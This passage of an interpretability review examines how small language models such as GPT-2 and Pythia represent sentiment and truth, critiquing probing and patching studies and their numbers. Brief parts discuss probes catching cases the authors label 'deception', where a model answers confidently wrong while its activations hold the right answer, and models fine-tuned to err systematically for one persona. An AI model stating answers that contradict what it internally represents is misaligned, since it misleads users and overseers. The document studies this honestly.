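| Average of word vectors | 80.1% | 32.7% |
| Linear probe on GPT-2 small | 87.5% | 49.2% |
| The same probe, with a prompt after the review | 89.4% | 49.4% |
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on the task | 91.4% | 50.2% |

On the two-way task, chance is about 50%, so word counts alone achieve about 85% of the probe's gain over chance. The probe beats word pairs by 4.4 points, or about 80 of the 1,821 test sentences, which is too much to attribute to luck. GPT-2 may combine words in ways that word pairs miss. It may also capture the sentiment of rare words better, because it was trained on far more text than the Treebank's 6,920 training sentences. A probe on the average of GPT-2's input embeddings would separate these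 two explanations, because it would benefit from GPT-2's larger training set but not from the processing in its layers.

Saunshi and colleagues also found that much of this information is present in GPT-2's next-word predictions. They trained a linear classifier on only the probabilities that GPT-2 assigned to about 30 possible next words, without the final vector, and it was 82.6% accurate. Using just one or two words per class gave 78.7%. GPT-2 assigns higher probabilities to favourable words after a favourable review, and a classifier can read the sentiment from those probabilities. Tracking sentiment is useful for predicting the next word, whether GPT-2 does it by adding up the sentiment of individual words or by something more elaborate.

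### "You never fail"

Negation is a sharper test than overall accuracy. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you" and projected each token's vector onto a sentiment direction at each layer. The embedding of "fail" would be the same if "always" replaced "never", and its projection is still negative in the first couple of layers. A few layers later it is positive. "Doubt" changes in the same way, while "like" goes from positive to negative.

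They then repeated the measurement on 27 short examples, comparing the score at the negated word after layer 1 with its score after layer 10. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Method used to find the direction | Scores that changed sign | Median size of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 27 of 27 (100%) | 86% |
| DAS | 26 of 27 (96%) | 107% |
| K-means | 26 of 27 (96%) | 69% |
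| Mean difference | 24 of 27 (89%) | 45% |
| PCA | 21 of 27 (78%) | 44% |

The size is apparently the word's new distance from the average activation as a percentage of its old distance. At 100%, a word would end up as far on the positive side as it began on the negative side, so 44% and 45% are partial reversals. Partial reversals may suit the language better than full ones, since "not terrible" is weaker praise than "great".

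Bag-of-words scores are fixed, so this result is hard to explain by simply adding them up. By layer 10, 78% to 100% of the scores had changed sign, whereas only about half would have if they had faded into noise. A general upward drift with depth doesn't explain the result either, because "like" became negative. However, there were only 27 examples, and a matched set without negation ("You always fail") would show more directly how much of the change comes from the negating word.

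The feed-forward layers can produce this flip because their neurons respond to combinations of signals. Suppose "fail" starts with a score of −1, and a neuron switches on only when the vector at "fail" also contains a signal that a negating word came before it. If the neuron then adds 2 along the sentiment direction, the score becomes +1. The neuron stays off after "always", so the score remains −1.

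Tigges and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 small that resemble this one. Most neurons' outputs are nearly at right angles to the sentiment direction, but a few align with it strongly. Neuron 1605 in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation, and neuron 671 in layer 5 responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't". In layer 6, neuron 1237 responds to "but" after "not bad". (Researchers number layers, heads and neurons from zero, so layer 3 is the fourth.)

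They traced the "hesitate" neuron back through the network by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". One contributor is a head in layer 1. At "hesitate", this head reads from the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Two heads in layer 3 and the feed-forward part of layer 2 also contribute. They call these examples anecdotal, and they did not test how much of the effect on the 27 examples such neurons explain.

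The example also shows the limits of the negation test. In "never fail", "don't doubt" and "not hesitate", the negating word comes immediately before the word it affects, so a table of word pairs would handle all three. The flips are therefore evidence against a model that only adds up word scores, but not against one that also stores scores for common word pairs.

GPT-2 cannot always correct a word's sentiment score at the word itself. In "The jokes work in none of the scenes", the vector at "work" receives no information from "none" because "none" comes later. Any correction has to happen at a later token, so the model needs some way to collect sentiment from earlier words.

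### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small determines the sentiment of the toy film reviews, which end with "Conclusion: This movie is". They worked backwards from the model's output at the final "is" using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only the information passing from one component to another.

Among the attention heads that affect the verdict directly, four reduced the logit difference by at least 5% when patched: 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4, where 8.5 means head 5 in layer 8. Heads 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4 read mostly from the adjective and the verb, as one would expect. But 8.5 reads mainly from the second "movie", and 9.2 also reads from it.

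The word "movie" appears in every review, so its embedding can't indicate whether the review is positive or negative. To find how sentiment reaches that token, the researchers patched the inputs to heads 8.5 and 9.2. They found that heads 7.1 and 7.5 read from the adjective and the verb and write sentiment to the second "movie". Their output there affects the model's prediction through heads 8.5 and 9.2, shifting the logit difference by 7% and 4% respectively. A lower threshold added three more heads to the circuit.

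| Heads | Read from | Write to |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Adjective and verb | Second "movie" |
| 8.5, 9.10 | Second "movie" | Final "is" |
| 9.2 | Second "movie" and adjective | Final "is" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Adjective and verb | Final "is" |

Sentiment thus reaches the end of the prompt by two routes, one direct and one through "movie". The paper calls the second route summarization, because the model gathers sentiment at a neutral token and later reads it from there. This route seems to carry less of the sentiment in GPT-2 small, given shifts of 7% and 4%.

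The circuit shows how sentiment moves through GPT-2, but it doesn't show that the model does more than add up the sentiment of individual words. The adjective and the verb always have the same sentiment in this template, so a model can classify every review correctly by copying the two words' sentiment scores to the end and summing them. Attention heads are well suited to this because each one adds its output to the residual stream.

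Together, the circuit and the negation test suggest how GPT-2 might handle a sentence like "I thought this movie was never dull". Early and middle layers could change the score at "dull", and the heads in layers 6 to 11 could then collect the corrected score. This is only a hypothesis, because the researchers traced the circuit on reviews without negation. They also focused on attention heads, although most of their evidence on negation concerns feed-forward neurons.

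### A task that adding cannot solve

The mood stories are a harder test. In one, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and the text ends with "John feels very". The matching story swaps their preferences, which changes the right continuation from "nervous" to "excited". Both stories contain exactly the same words, so every bag-of-words model gives them the same score. Word pairs help a little, because "John hates" and "John loves" differ, but the model still has to use the pair that matches the name at the end.

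Pythia-2.8b's success on this task is the best evidence that models at this scale do more than add up the sentiment of individual words. But Pythia-2.8b is at the top of the size range, so its success isn't evidence that GPT-2 small does the same.

Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment information in Pythia-2.8b passes through punctuation. Several attention heads move information from the comma after the relevant preference ("John hates parties,") to the repeated name or to "feels" near the end. Later heads move information from those two tokens to the final position, where the model chooses between "excited" and "nervous". One head in layer 12 carries most of the information that goes from the comma to the name.

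An attention head's pattern determines how much it reads from each token, and the value vectors determine what it receives. To measure how much sentiment information passes through the punctuation, the researchers replaced value vectors with those from the opposite story. They kept the attention pattern fixed so that the model could not shift attention to other tokens.

In Pythia-2.8b, the punctuation matters about as much as the words. Replacing the values at the phrases before the commas, while keeping the original values at the punctuation, changed the logit difference by 38%. Replacing only the values at commas and full stops changed it by 37%, and replacing all the values changed it by 75%.

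The even split does not hold in every model. In Gemma-2B, Tigges and colleagues report changes of 68% for the phrases, 42% for the punctuation and 152% for everything. In Qwen-1.8B, the figures are 71%, 72% and 181%. In both models, the separate effects add up to less than the whole, so the two routes interact and the punctuation's share cannot be determined exactly.

The full stops also mattered more, relative to the phrases, when more text followed the preference. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences after each preference in the stories and compared the effect of patching the full stops with that of patching the phrases. With nothing inserted, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. Four points on one template are weak evidence for a general trend, but an increase makes sense because later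 heads can get the preference from the full stop instead of having to find it among many words.

### Removing sentiment from commas

Real reviews are less tidy than these stories, so Tigges and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8b on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept those that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then used mean-ablation in every layer.

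| What they ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| DAS sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | 76% |
| DAS sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 36% |
| The whole vector, commas only | 81% | 38% |
| Random directions, all tokens | above 99% | below 2% |

The accuracies in the middle column come from the 2024 abstract, and the losses in the right column come from the 2023 abstract. The comma ablation lowered accuracy by 18 points and the full ablation lowered it by 38, so the comma loss is 47% of the full loss. The 2023 wording, "nearly half of which (36%)", is easy to misread as 36% of the 76%.

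A fair reading of that ratio is that removing sentiment at the commas alone does substantial damage, even though commas have no sentiment of their own. It does not mean that commas hold 47% of the model's sentiment information. The same information may sit at a comma and at several other tokens, in which case ablating one copy does little unless the others are ablated too. Information can also pass through a comma on its way elsewhere.

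The third row of the table is the most reliable because it does not depend on DAS. Replacing the whole vector at each comma with the average comma vector cannot activate a dormant pathway along a badly chosen direction. But it also removes everything else stored there, such as the topic or the structure of the clause, so this result alone doesn't show that losing sentiment caused the effect. The similar result for the sentiment direction (18 points, against 19) makes that likely. Ablating another common neutral word, such as "the", would help test whether commas are special.

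The sentiment stored at commas is evidence that attention gathers sentiment from other words. It doesn't show how the model combines that sentiment, because a comma could hold a running total of the word scores so far. The mood stories are more informative than the Treebank on that question.

### Hatua's early and late layers

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) tested the hypothesis that the first layers of GPT-2 small detect the sentiment of individual words and the middle layers adjust it to the context. Hatua trained a linear probe for sentiment on the model's final layer, where it was 95% accurate on held-out data. For each pair of sentences, he then patched activations from one into the other, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probe's output changed.

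Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its largest effects in layers 0 to 3. The effects there varied little between contexts, with an average variability of 0.038, compared with 0.356 in the later layers. To test the effect of context, Hatua used 8,000 pairs covering phenomena such as negation, sarcasm and intensifiers. The effects of these phenomena peaked either in layers 0 to 2 or in layer 11. Hatua concluded that GPT-2 integrates context mainly in its last layers, through one shared mechanism.

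The choice of outcome measure weakens this conclusion. For example, the probe might be applied to the vector at the full stop in "It was always good." and "It was never good." Patching the full stop at the embeddings doesn't change the probe's output, because both sentences have the same full stop in the same position. Patching it after the last layer gives the probe the other sentence's vector, so its output changes completely. The effect must therefore rise from zero to its maximum between these two points, regardless of where GPT-2 combined "never" with "good".

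Patching "never" instead gives the opposite curve. At the embeddings, this is the same as changing the word itself, so the effect is complete. After the last layer, the vector at "never" can no longer influence the full stop, so the effect is zero. Patching all positions at once would give the complete effect in every layer. The layer where an effect peaks depends heavily on which tokens the researcher patches. Hatua patched the sentiment word itself in the word-level test, but did not specify the positions for the contextual test in the method section.

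The study's own results suggest the same problem. Three of the phenomena that peak in layer 11, labelled strong positive, medium intensity and intensified swap, replace a positive word with a negative one, such as "incredible" with "abysmal". Hatua made the same change in the word-level test, where the effects were largest in layers 0 to 3. GPT-2 should not process the same kind of change early in one test and late in the other, so the discrepancy more likely comes from a difference in measurement.

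Many of the pairs also differ in length. "Not nice" has one more token than "nice", so every later word shifts by one position. Unless the researcher realigns the sentences, patching by position then replaces one word's vector with a different word's. Tigges and colleagues avoided this by matching the lengths of the sentences in each pair.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It describes 14 phenomena but reports results for 15, and it gives the share that peaks in layer 11 as 57% in some places and 53% in others. The extra phenomenon is probably a duplicate, since "conditional vs actual" appears in both the early and the late group. Counting it once, as late, gives 8 of 14 late (57%) and 6 of 14 early (43%), which matches one set of the paper's percentages. The 53% figure is 8 of 15.

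The claim that 13 of the 15 phenomena share the same three most important layers, 9, 10 and 11, is harder to reconcile with the reported peaks. Seven phenomena peak in layer 0, 1 or 2, which must then be among their top three layers, leaving at most eight whose top three could be layers 9, 10 and 11. Both claims can be true only if "peak" and "most important" refer to different measurements.

Even taken at face value, the figures don't rule out a large contribution from the middle layers. By Hatua's measure, the contextual effect rises steadily through the layers without peaking in the middle, but layers 4 to 7 still account for 39% of the total, compared with 46% for layers 8 to 11 and 15% for layers 0 to 3.

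### Is there a conflict over the middle layers?

Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, found that the middle layers matter most, at least by one measure. They took directions from the toy reviews and patched them on Treebank phrases in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, 410M and 1.4B. The directions tended to work best near the middle of each model. They argue that if sentiment were only a property of the embeddings, patching should work best in the first or last layer. They suggest that models form abstract concepts in the middle layers, but call this speculative.

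This does not contradict Hatua's result, because Hatua measured where swapping activations moves a probe at the end of the network, while Tigges and colleagues measured where a direction found on film adjectives can control the verdict on other text. A peak in the middle is partly to be expected in their test too. In the first layers, the direction can act only on the scores of individual words. In the last layers, changes at those words have few layers left in which to reach the final token. The direction itself also stops working at the end of GPT-2 small, where it classified only 33.3% of held-out adjectives correctly after layer 12 (the last in that numbering), down from 91.7% after layers 10 and 11.

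The nine-head circuit fits both findings. Until about layer 6, most of the useful sentiment information in GPT-2 small is at the opinion words. Heads in layers 6 to 11 then move it to "movie" and to the final token. Patching the opinion words will therefore have the largest effects before this transfer, and patching the final token will have them after it. Neither result shows where the model computes the effect of "never" on "fail".

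French text gives slight evidence that the layers build up sentiment from parts. GPT-2 and Pythia split many French words into fragments, which have little sentiment by themselves. When Tigges and colleagues ran Pythia-2.8b on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, they saw no sensible sentiment scores in the first couple of layers but plausible ones in the intermediate layers. They judged this by eye and did not measure it.

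More direct evidence on negation comes from Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, though their study is about negation in general and not about sentiment. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates and compared the log-probability of the same next word t in GPT-2 small:

NES = log P(t | affirmative start) − log P(t | negated start)

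They then patched vectors from the affirmative start into the negated one, at the last token before t. Patching layers 4 and 5 changed the score most, and the most influential heads were in layers 4 to 6, especially 5.11 and 4.4. This result is a better guide than Hatua's to where negation has its effect, because the outcome is the model's own next-word prediction rather than a probe on the last layer.

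The study by Al Mofael and colleagues also has a flaw. It treats a positive score as a failure to process negation, and reports failure rates of up to 100%, for example on sentences with "likes". But a model that processes negation correctly should usually find "fly" more likely after "Birds can" than after "Birds cannot", which gives a positive score. The high failure rates may therefore be evidence that the model processes negation correctly, unless the target words suit the negated sentences better. The location of the effect does not depend on this interpretation, because the change in score is equally large whichever sign counts as correct.

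It is less certain whether GPT-2 small processes negation in the same place for ordinary text. On the 360 sentence pairs of xNot360, an independent negation dataset, ablating the chosen heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, a change of under 1% and in the opposite direction from the change on the templates. The chosen heads are in layers 4 to 6 and the negation neurons are in layers 3, 5 and 6, which suggests that GPT-2 small processes negation in roughly those layers, but so far the evidence comes from templates and a handful of neurons.

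## How accurately can truth be read from models of GPT-2's size?

Many words are positive or negative by themselves, so a model's embedding table can store much of a text's sentiment. But every word in the false statement "The city of Paris is in Japan" also occurs in true statements, so a model has to combine the words with a stored fact to represent whether the statement is true. A truth probe on a small model can therefore fail because the model lacks the fact, or because it has the fact but doesn't represent whether the statement agrees with it.

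### Recalling a fact and judging a statement

Completing "The capital of France is" requires only recall. Judging whether "The capital of France is London" is true also requires the model to compare the stated answer with the one it recalls and keep the result in its activations. Next-word prediction directly rewards recall, but less obviously rewards judgement, because the model can judge the statement only after the false word has appeared.

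Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave the model prompts about a subject such as the Space Needle and added noise to the subject's embeddings, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored internal vectors from the undisturbed run, one at a time. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, was especially effective at recovering the answer. Editing the weights of one such layer could also make the model give a different answer. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) studies recall in GPT-2 small by comparing the logits of a true and a false answer across layers for prompts such as "iPhone was developed by".

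These experiments show that GPT-2 stores facts and roughly where it retrieves them, but they don't show that true statements share an internal signal, which is what a truth probe looks for. GPT-2 could link Paris to France and the Spanish word "carne" to "meat" through separate associations that have no such signal in common.

### Truth probes on GPT-2 XL

The most direct evidence at this scale comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared two ways of getting answers from GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In the first, they prompted the model with a question and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. In the second, they trained a logistic regression probe on the last token's activations in the final layer, using question-answer pairs labelled correct or incorrect. Probes on other layers were similarly accurate.

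They used three datasets. BoolQ contains yes-no questions based on search queries, and CREAK contains true and false claims written by crowdworkers. SciQ contains science exam questions, and for each one they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer.

| Accuracy (%) | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or majority class | about 62 | 50 | about 50 |
| Asking GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
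| Probe on GPT-2 XL | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| Asking GPT-J | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe on GPT-J | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

Christopher Clark and colleagues introduced BoolQ in 2019 and reported a baseline of 62% accuracy for always giving the more common answer, "yes". The GPT-2 XL probe is only about one point better, which could easily be chance. The two models' identical score of 61.8% is also what we would see if both had answered "true" to every question. BoolQ therefore provides almost no evidence that either model's activations contain the answers.

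The other two datasets are more informative. On SciQ, asking the model is close to a recall test, because the model only has to assign the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, and GPT-2 XL does this fairly well. On CREAK, the model has to choose between the words "true" and "false" after a claim, and both models perform at chance. Yet the probe on GPT-2 XL scores 13.5 points above chance, so the activations contain information that helps separate true claims from false ones.

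The study has no control task and no classifier trained on the words alone, so the probe may have relied on differences in how people write true and false claims rather than on a representation of truth. The researchers also trained and tested each probe on a single dataset. A direction that works on CREAK might not work on SciQ, so the results don't show that GPT-2 XL has one direction for truth in general.

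### Why the probe and the answers disagree

It is tempting to conclude from the CREAK result that GPT-2 XL "knows" the truth but doesn't say it. Liu and colleagues argue that this is mostly the wrong explanation. They divide the cases where the probe does better than the model's answer into three types:

- In *confabulation*, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe is unsure.
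- In *heterogeneity*, the probe and the model's answers are each better on different questions.
- In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. The researchers use the word for consistency with earlier work and do not claim that the models have intentions.

Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident disagreements were rare.

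Much of the probe's advantage comes from calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier gives answers a probability of, for example, 70%, about 70% of them are right. In GPT-J, the probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, but the model's own answers were reasonably calibrated only on SciQ.

Poor calibration can lower a model's accuracy even when its output separates true claims from false ones. For example, a model that gives the word "true" a probability of 0.8 after every true claim and 0.7 after every false one always answers "true". Its accuracy on a balanced dataset is 50%, but its AUC is 1, and moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would make every answer correct. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of larger models, Marks and Tegmark (2023) set the threshold so that the model labelled half the statements true, which raised accuracy by a few percentage points. Without AUCs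 for GPT-2 XL's answers on CREAK, we can't tell how much of the 12.4-point gap between asking and probing is due to the threshold. Liu and colleagues also used only one prompt template per experiment and thought that better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK.

The comparison is also uneven because the probe learns from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. To reduce this difference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-answer pairs and then asked it the questions. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was about 85.7% on SciQ and 67.5% on CREAK, which is 6.9 and 4.0 points above the original probe, but about 61.2% on BoolQ, which is 1.7 points below it. With suitable training, the model's answers can be more accurate than a linear probe, although fine-tuning may also teach the model new facts or quirks of the dataset.

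Combining the two methods provides a test of heterogeneity. If the probe and the model's answers made errors on exactly the same questions, combining them would add little. Liu and colleagues took a weighted average:

p(combined) = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(asking)

They chose λ on 500 validation examples. For GPT-2 XL, the combination improved on the probe only on SciQ, from 78.8% to 79.7%. For GPT-J, it improved on all three datasets, most of all on SciQ, from 88.6% to 90.5%. In the paper's table, these SciQ gains are 0.9 and 1.9 points, while the probe's own advantage over asking is 2.7 and 4.5 points, so the paper is wrong to describe the two as nearly equal. Still, the gains suggest that a linear probe misses some of the information the models use to answer.

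### Other models below 3 billion parameters

There is very little evidence for smaller models. Few, if any, published studies seem to have tested truth probes on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium or the small models in Meta's OPT family. A few studies cover other models of this size, but most measure something slightly different from whether a finished statement is true.

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model would recall a fact about a city, film, song or football player. They probed the last token before the answer, when the input did not yet contain a complete statement. They labelled a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely tokens than in the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse was true.

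| Model | Test AUC | Accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.551 | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.842 | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.857 | 82.7% | 74.6% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.846 | 79.4% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.896 | 82.0% | 50.9% |

The probe on Pythia-70M only matches the majority-class baseline, and its AUC is close to chance. The probe on Pythia-1.4B has a much higher AUC, so the signal appears somewhere between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, a range that includes GPT-2 small, medium and large.

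Tamoyan and colleagues also report that the gain over the baseline grows with model size. However, the AUC stays almost the same among the three larger Pythia models, and the gain grows mainly because the baseline falls. The larger models recall more of the facts, so the two classes are closer in size.

Part of the signal could come from the type of question. If a model usually recalls a city's country but rarely a song's performer, a probe could do well just by recognising which relation the prompt asks about. A probe on an untrained Pythia-1.4B scored no better than the baseline, which is some evidence against this shortcut. But about 80% of the examples have the same label, which makes accuracy an insensitive measure.

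Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes can identify correct answers. They fine-tuned eight models, including Pythia-410M, 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B, on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. The best method reached an average AUC of 0.79 against the correct answers, compared with 0.87 for probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts and 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's wrong labels.

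These averages include models of up to 12 billion parameters. The study breaks down the results by size only in a plot, where probes recover a larger share of the gap in more capable models. The four Pythia models below 3 billion parameters must still have averaged an AUC of at least 0.73, because the overall average is 0.87 and the four larger models could not have scored above 1. This minimum applies to models fine-tuned on the same kind of question, and the 12 datasets include arithmetic and sentiment as well as facts.

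Sentiment was much easier to read from the same models than the authorship of a book, even after fine-tuning on both tasks. In Alice's contexts, the average AUC on hard questions was 0.99 for the sentiment of Amazon reviews, 0.87 for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere and 0.64 for who wrote a book. By the same reasoning, the four smaller models scored 0.97 or above on sentiment.

A high score may also reflect a related property instead of the intended one. In the dataset on regional capitals, Bob's wrong rule was to say "yes" if the city was the largest in its region. Probes trained on this rule still scored 0.89 against the correct answers, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the correct labels. The largest city is so often the capital that a high score hardly shows which of the two properties a probe detects.

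Two newer studies examine truth representations in modern small models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that the truthfulness signal in Gemma-2-2B is strongest in the middle layers, while sentiment consolidates later. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) covers 14 models and derives its truth direction from the differences between a model's activations on matched true and false statements (minimal pairs).

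Tests of model outputs roughly indicate small models' factual ability. On SciQ with all four answer options, where chance is 25%, Biderman and colleagues report 64.2% for Pythia-70M, 76.4% for 160M, 80.8% for 410M and 83.7% for 1B. These scores aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. The usual software for this test puts a supporting passage before each question, which probably explains why even the 70M model does well.

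Results are much worse on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. No model tested, including the 125M-parameter GPT-Neo, did significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version. The 6-billion-parameter model in the same comparison was 12% less truthful than the 125M one. The effect of model size therefore depends on what kind of truth a dataset tests.

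### What changes in larger models

The best evidence on how truth representations change with size comes from models much larger than GPT-2. Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements about facts the models had very likely learned, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They trained a probe on one type of statement and tested it on the others.

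The probes generalised better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations with every probing method tested. A word-based shortcut is unlikely to explain this, because the two datasets share almost no content words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the published probes for these two models transferred substantially better than classifiers that used only the wording of the statements.

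Marks and Tegmark also used PCA to plot statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y":

| Model | Main pattern in the plot |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Statements cluster by surface features, such as whether they contain "eighty" |
| LLaMA-2-13B | True and false statements separate, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" |
| LLaMA-2-70B | True and false statements separate in the same direction for both |

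The researchers suggest that small models represent surface features and that more abstract concepts, possibly including truth, emerge as models get larger. The plots are weaker evidence for this than the probes, because the 7B model could represent the truth of these comparisons along a direction that PCA doesn't pick out.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a truth direction learned from affirmative statements also works on negated ones. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted a topic as a success if the AUC was above 0.5.

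| Models (base and instruction-tuned) | Topics on which probes generalised |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that not every model has a consistent truth direction and that more capable models are more likely to have one. Parameter count doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger but older Llama-2-13B. To check whether the probes could create the signal, the researchers also tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, the probes' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 for the random-weight model, compared with 1.0 for the trained one.

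However, a model can store the relevant facts and still fail on negated statements. Suppose a probe measures how closely a city is associated with a country. It will score "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Japan", which is correct, but it will also score "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Japan", which is wrong. Its AUC would be close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The 0 of 6 result for Llama-2-7B is therefore evidence against a consistent truth direction, but not against a direction that separates true from false affirmative statements.

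### What this suggests about GPT-2

The smallest model in these two comparisons has 7 billion parameters, more than four times as many as GPT-2 XL and about 56 times as many as GPT-2 small. If the trend continues in smaller models, GPT-2 is unlikely to have a single truth direction that works across topics and still works on negated statements. We should expect this by default, even if a probe scores highly on one set of affirmative statements. We should also expect probes to be less accurate on factual questions in general, because smaller models store fewer facts. Consistent with this, probes on GPT-J scored 9.8 points higher on SciQ and 7.5 points higher on CREAK than probes on the smaller GPT-2 XL.

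But this trend doesn't establish the size below which truth representations disappear. Marks and Tegmark tested three sizes from one family, and all eight of Bao and colleagues' models come from two generations of Llama. Training clearly matters as well as size. In the recall study by Tamoyan and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B had a higher AUC than Pythia-12B, a model several times its size. A modern model of GPT-2 XL's size might therefore represent truth much better than GPT-2 XL does. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports only modest final scores for Pythia even at 6.9 billion parameters, and suggests that the Pythia models had too little training for their size.

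The low scores for small models are also ambiguous. Marks and Tegmark chose facts that LLaMA-2 was likely to have learned, whereas Liu and colleagues used general questions and claims, many of which may involve facts GPT-2 XL never learned. Its 63.5% on CREAK could mean that it represents truth poorly, or that it represents truth well for the facts it has learned but lacks many of the facts tested. Researchers could find facts that GPT-2 completes correctly, then probe it only on true and false statements about them. A low score on this test would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't represent truth.

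## How do dataset choices create or remove a truth signal?

On GPT-2 XL, the same kind of truth probe did about one point better than the baseline on one dataset and almost 29 points better on another. Much of what a truth probe measures therefore depends on the sentences in the dataset. Few researchers, if any, have systematically varied the sentences when probing GPT-2 itself, but a recent preprint does so with models of similar size.

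In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, released in July 2026, Francesco Karim Vicidomini measured truth directions in 14 models with about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. All 14 are newer than GPT-2 and were trained on far more text. Vicidomini is an independent researcher and the sole author, so others need to confirm the numbers. The code and the command behind each table are public, which should make that easier.

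### One direction from paired sentences

Vicidomini uses minimal pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." For each pair, the model's activations at the last token give a difference:

d = h(true sentence) − h(false sentence)

The two sentences share a subject and a template, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common. The truth axis is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

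(d₁·v)² + (d₂·v)² + … + (dₙ·v)²

The top singular direction of the matrix whose rows are the within-pair differences d maximizes the sum of squared projections of d, so it can differ from the mean difference. Swapping the labels within a pair changes the sign of d but not the squared projection, so the axis stays the same and the labels decide only which end counts as true. Someone still has to know the facts to write the pairs.

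Choosing the best of many layers inflates the score, and Vicidomini used a permutation test to measure by how much. The test randomly swaps the labels within each pair, repeats the whole procedure, including the search over layers, and records the best AUC on held-out pairs. For 45 pairs of well-known facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best AUC averaged 0.588 over 200 such runs and was below 0.664 in 95% of them. The real labels gave 0.938, which none of the 200 runs reached, so the estimated p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

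This makes luck and layer selection very unlikely explanations. It does not rule out shortcuts, because permuting the labels also breaks any link between truth and particular words. If "star" occurred mostly in true sentences, a probe would score higher with the real labels than with the permuted ones, even if the model encoded nothing about the Sun.

### Where to read the activation

Both sentences about the Sun end in a full stop. Without it, one ends in "star" and the other in "planet", which changes the information available to a probe on the last token.

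When the sentences end with a full stop, the two vectors are identical at the embedding layer, so the AUC there is exactly 0.5. When Vicidomini removed the full stop, the AUC at that layer averaged 0.534 across six models, ranging from 0.480 to 0.549. Anything above chance there comes from the identity of the last word. The effect is small because most words in the dataset can complete both true and false sentences.

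A final full stop doesn't quite guarantee an AUC of 0.5 at GPT-2's embeddings, because they include position. The 14 models in the preprint handle position inside the attention layers instead. If the false answer takes two tokens and the true one takes one, the two full stops have different embeddings in GPT-2. To guarantee an AUC of 0.5, the paired answers would also need to have the same number of tokens.

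Removing the full stop had a larger effect on another measure, the AUC of a full linear probe minus that of the single axis. This gap averaged 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it, so truth looked almost one-dimensional when the last token was the answer. Vicidomini concludes that the single dimension was the answer word itself and not a property of the models. That seems too strong, since the word's embedding separates true from false so poorly. The activations at the answer word may also encode whether the word matches the model's prediction, and this signal could lie mostly along one direction.

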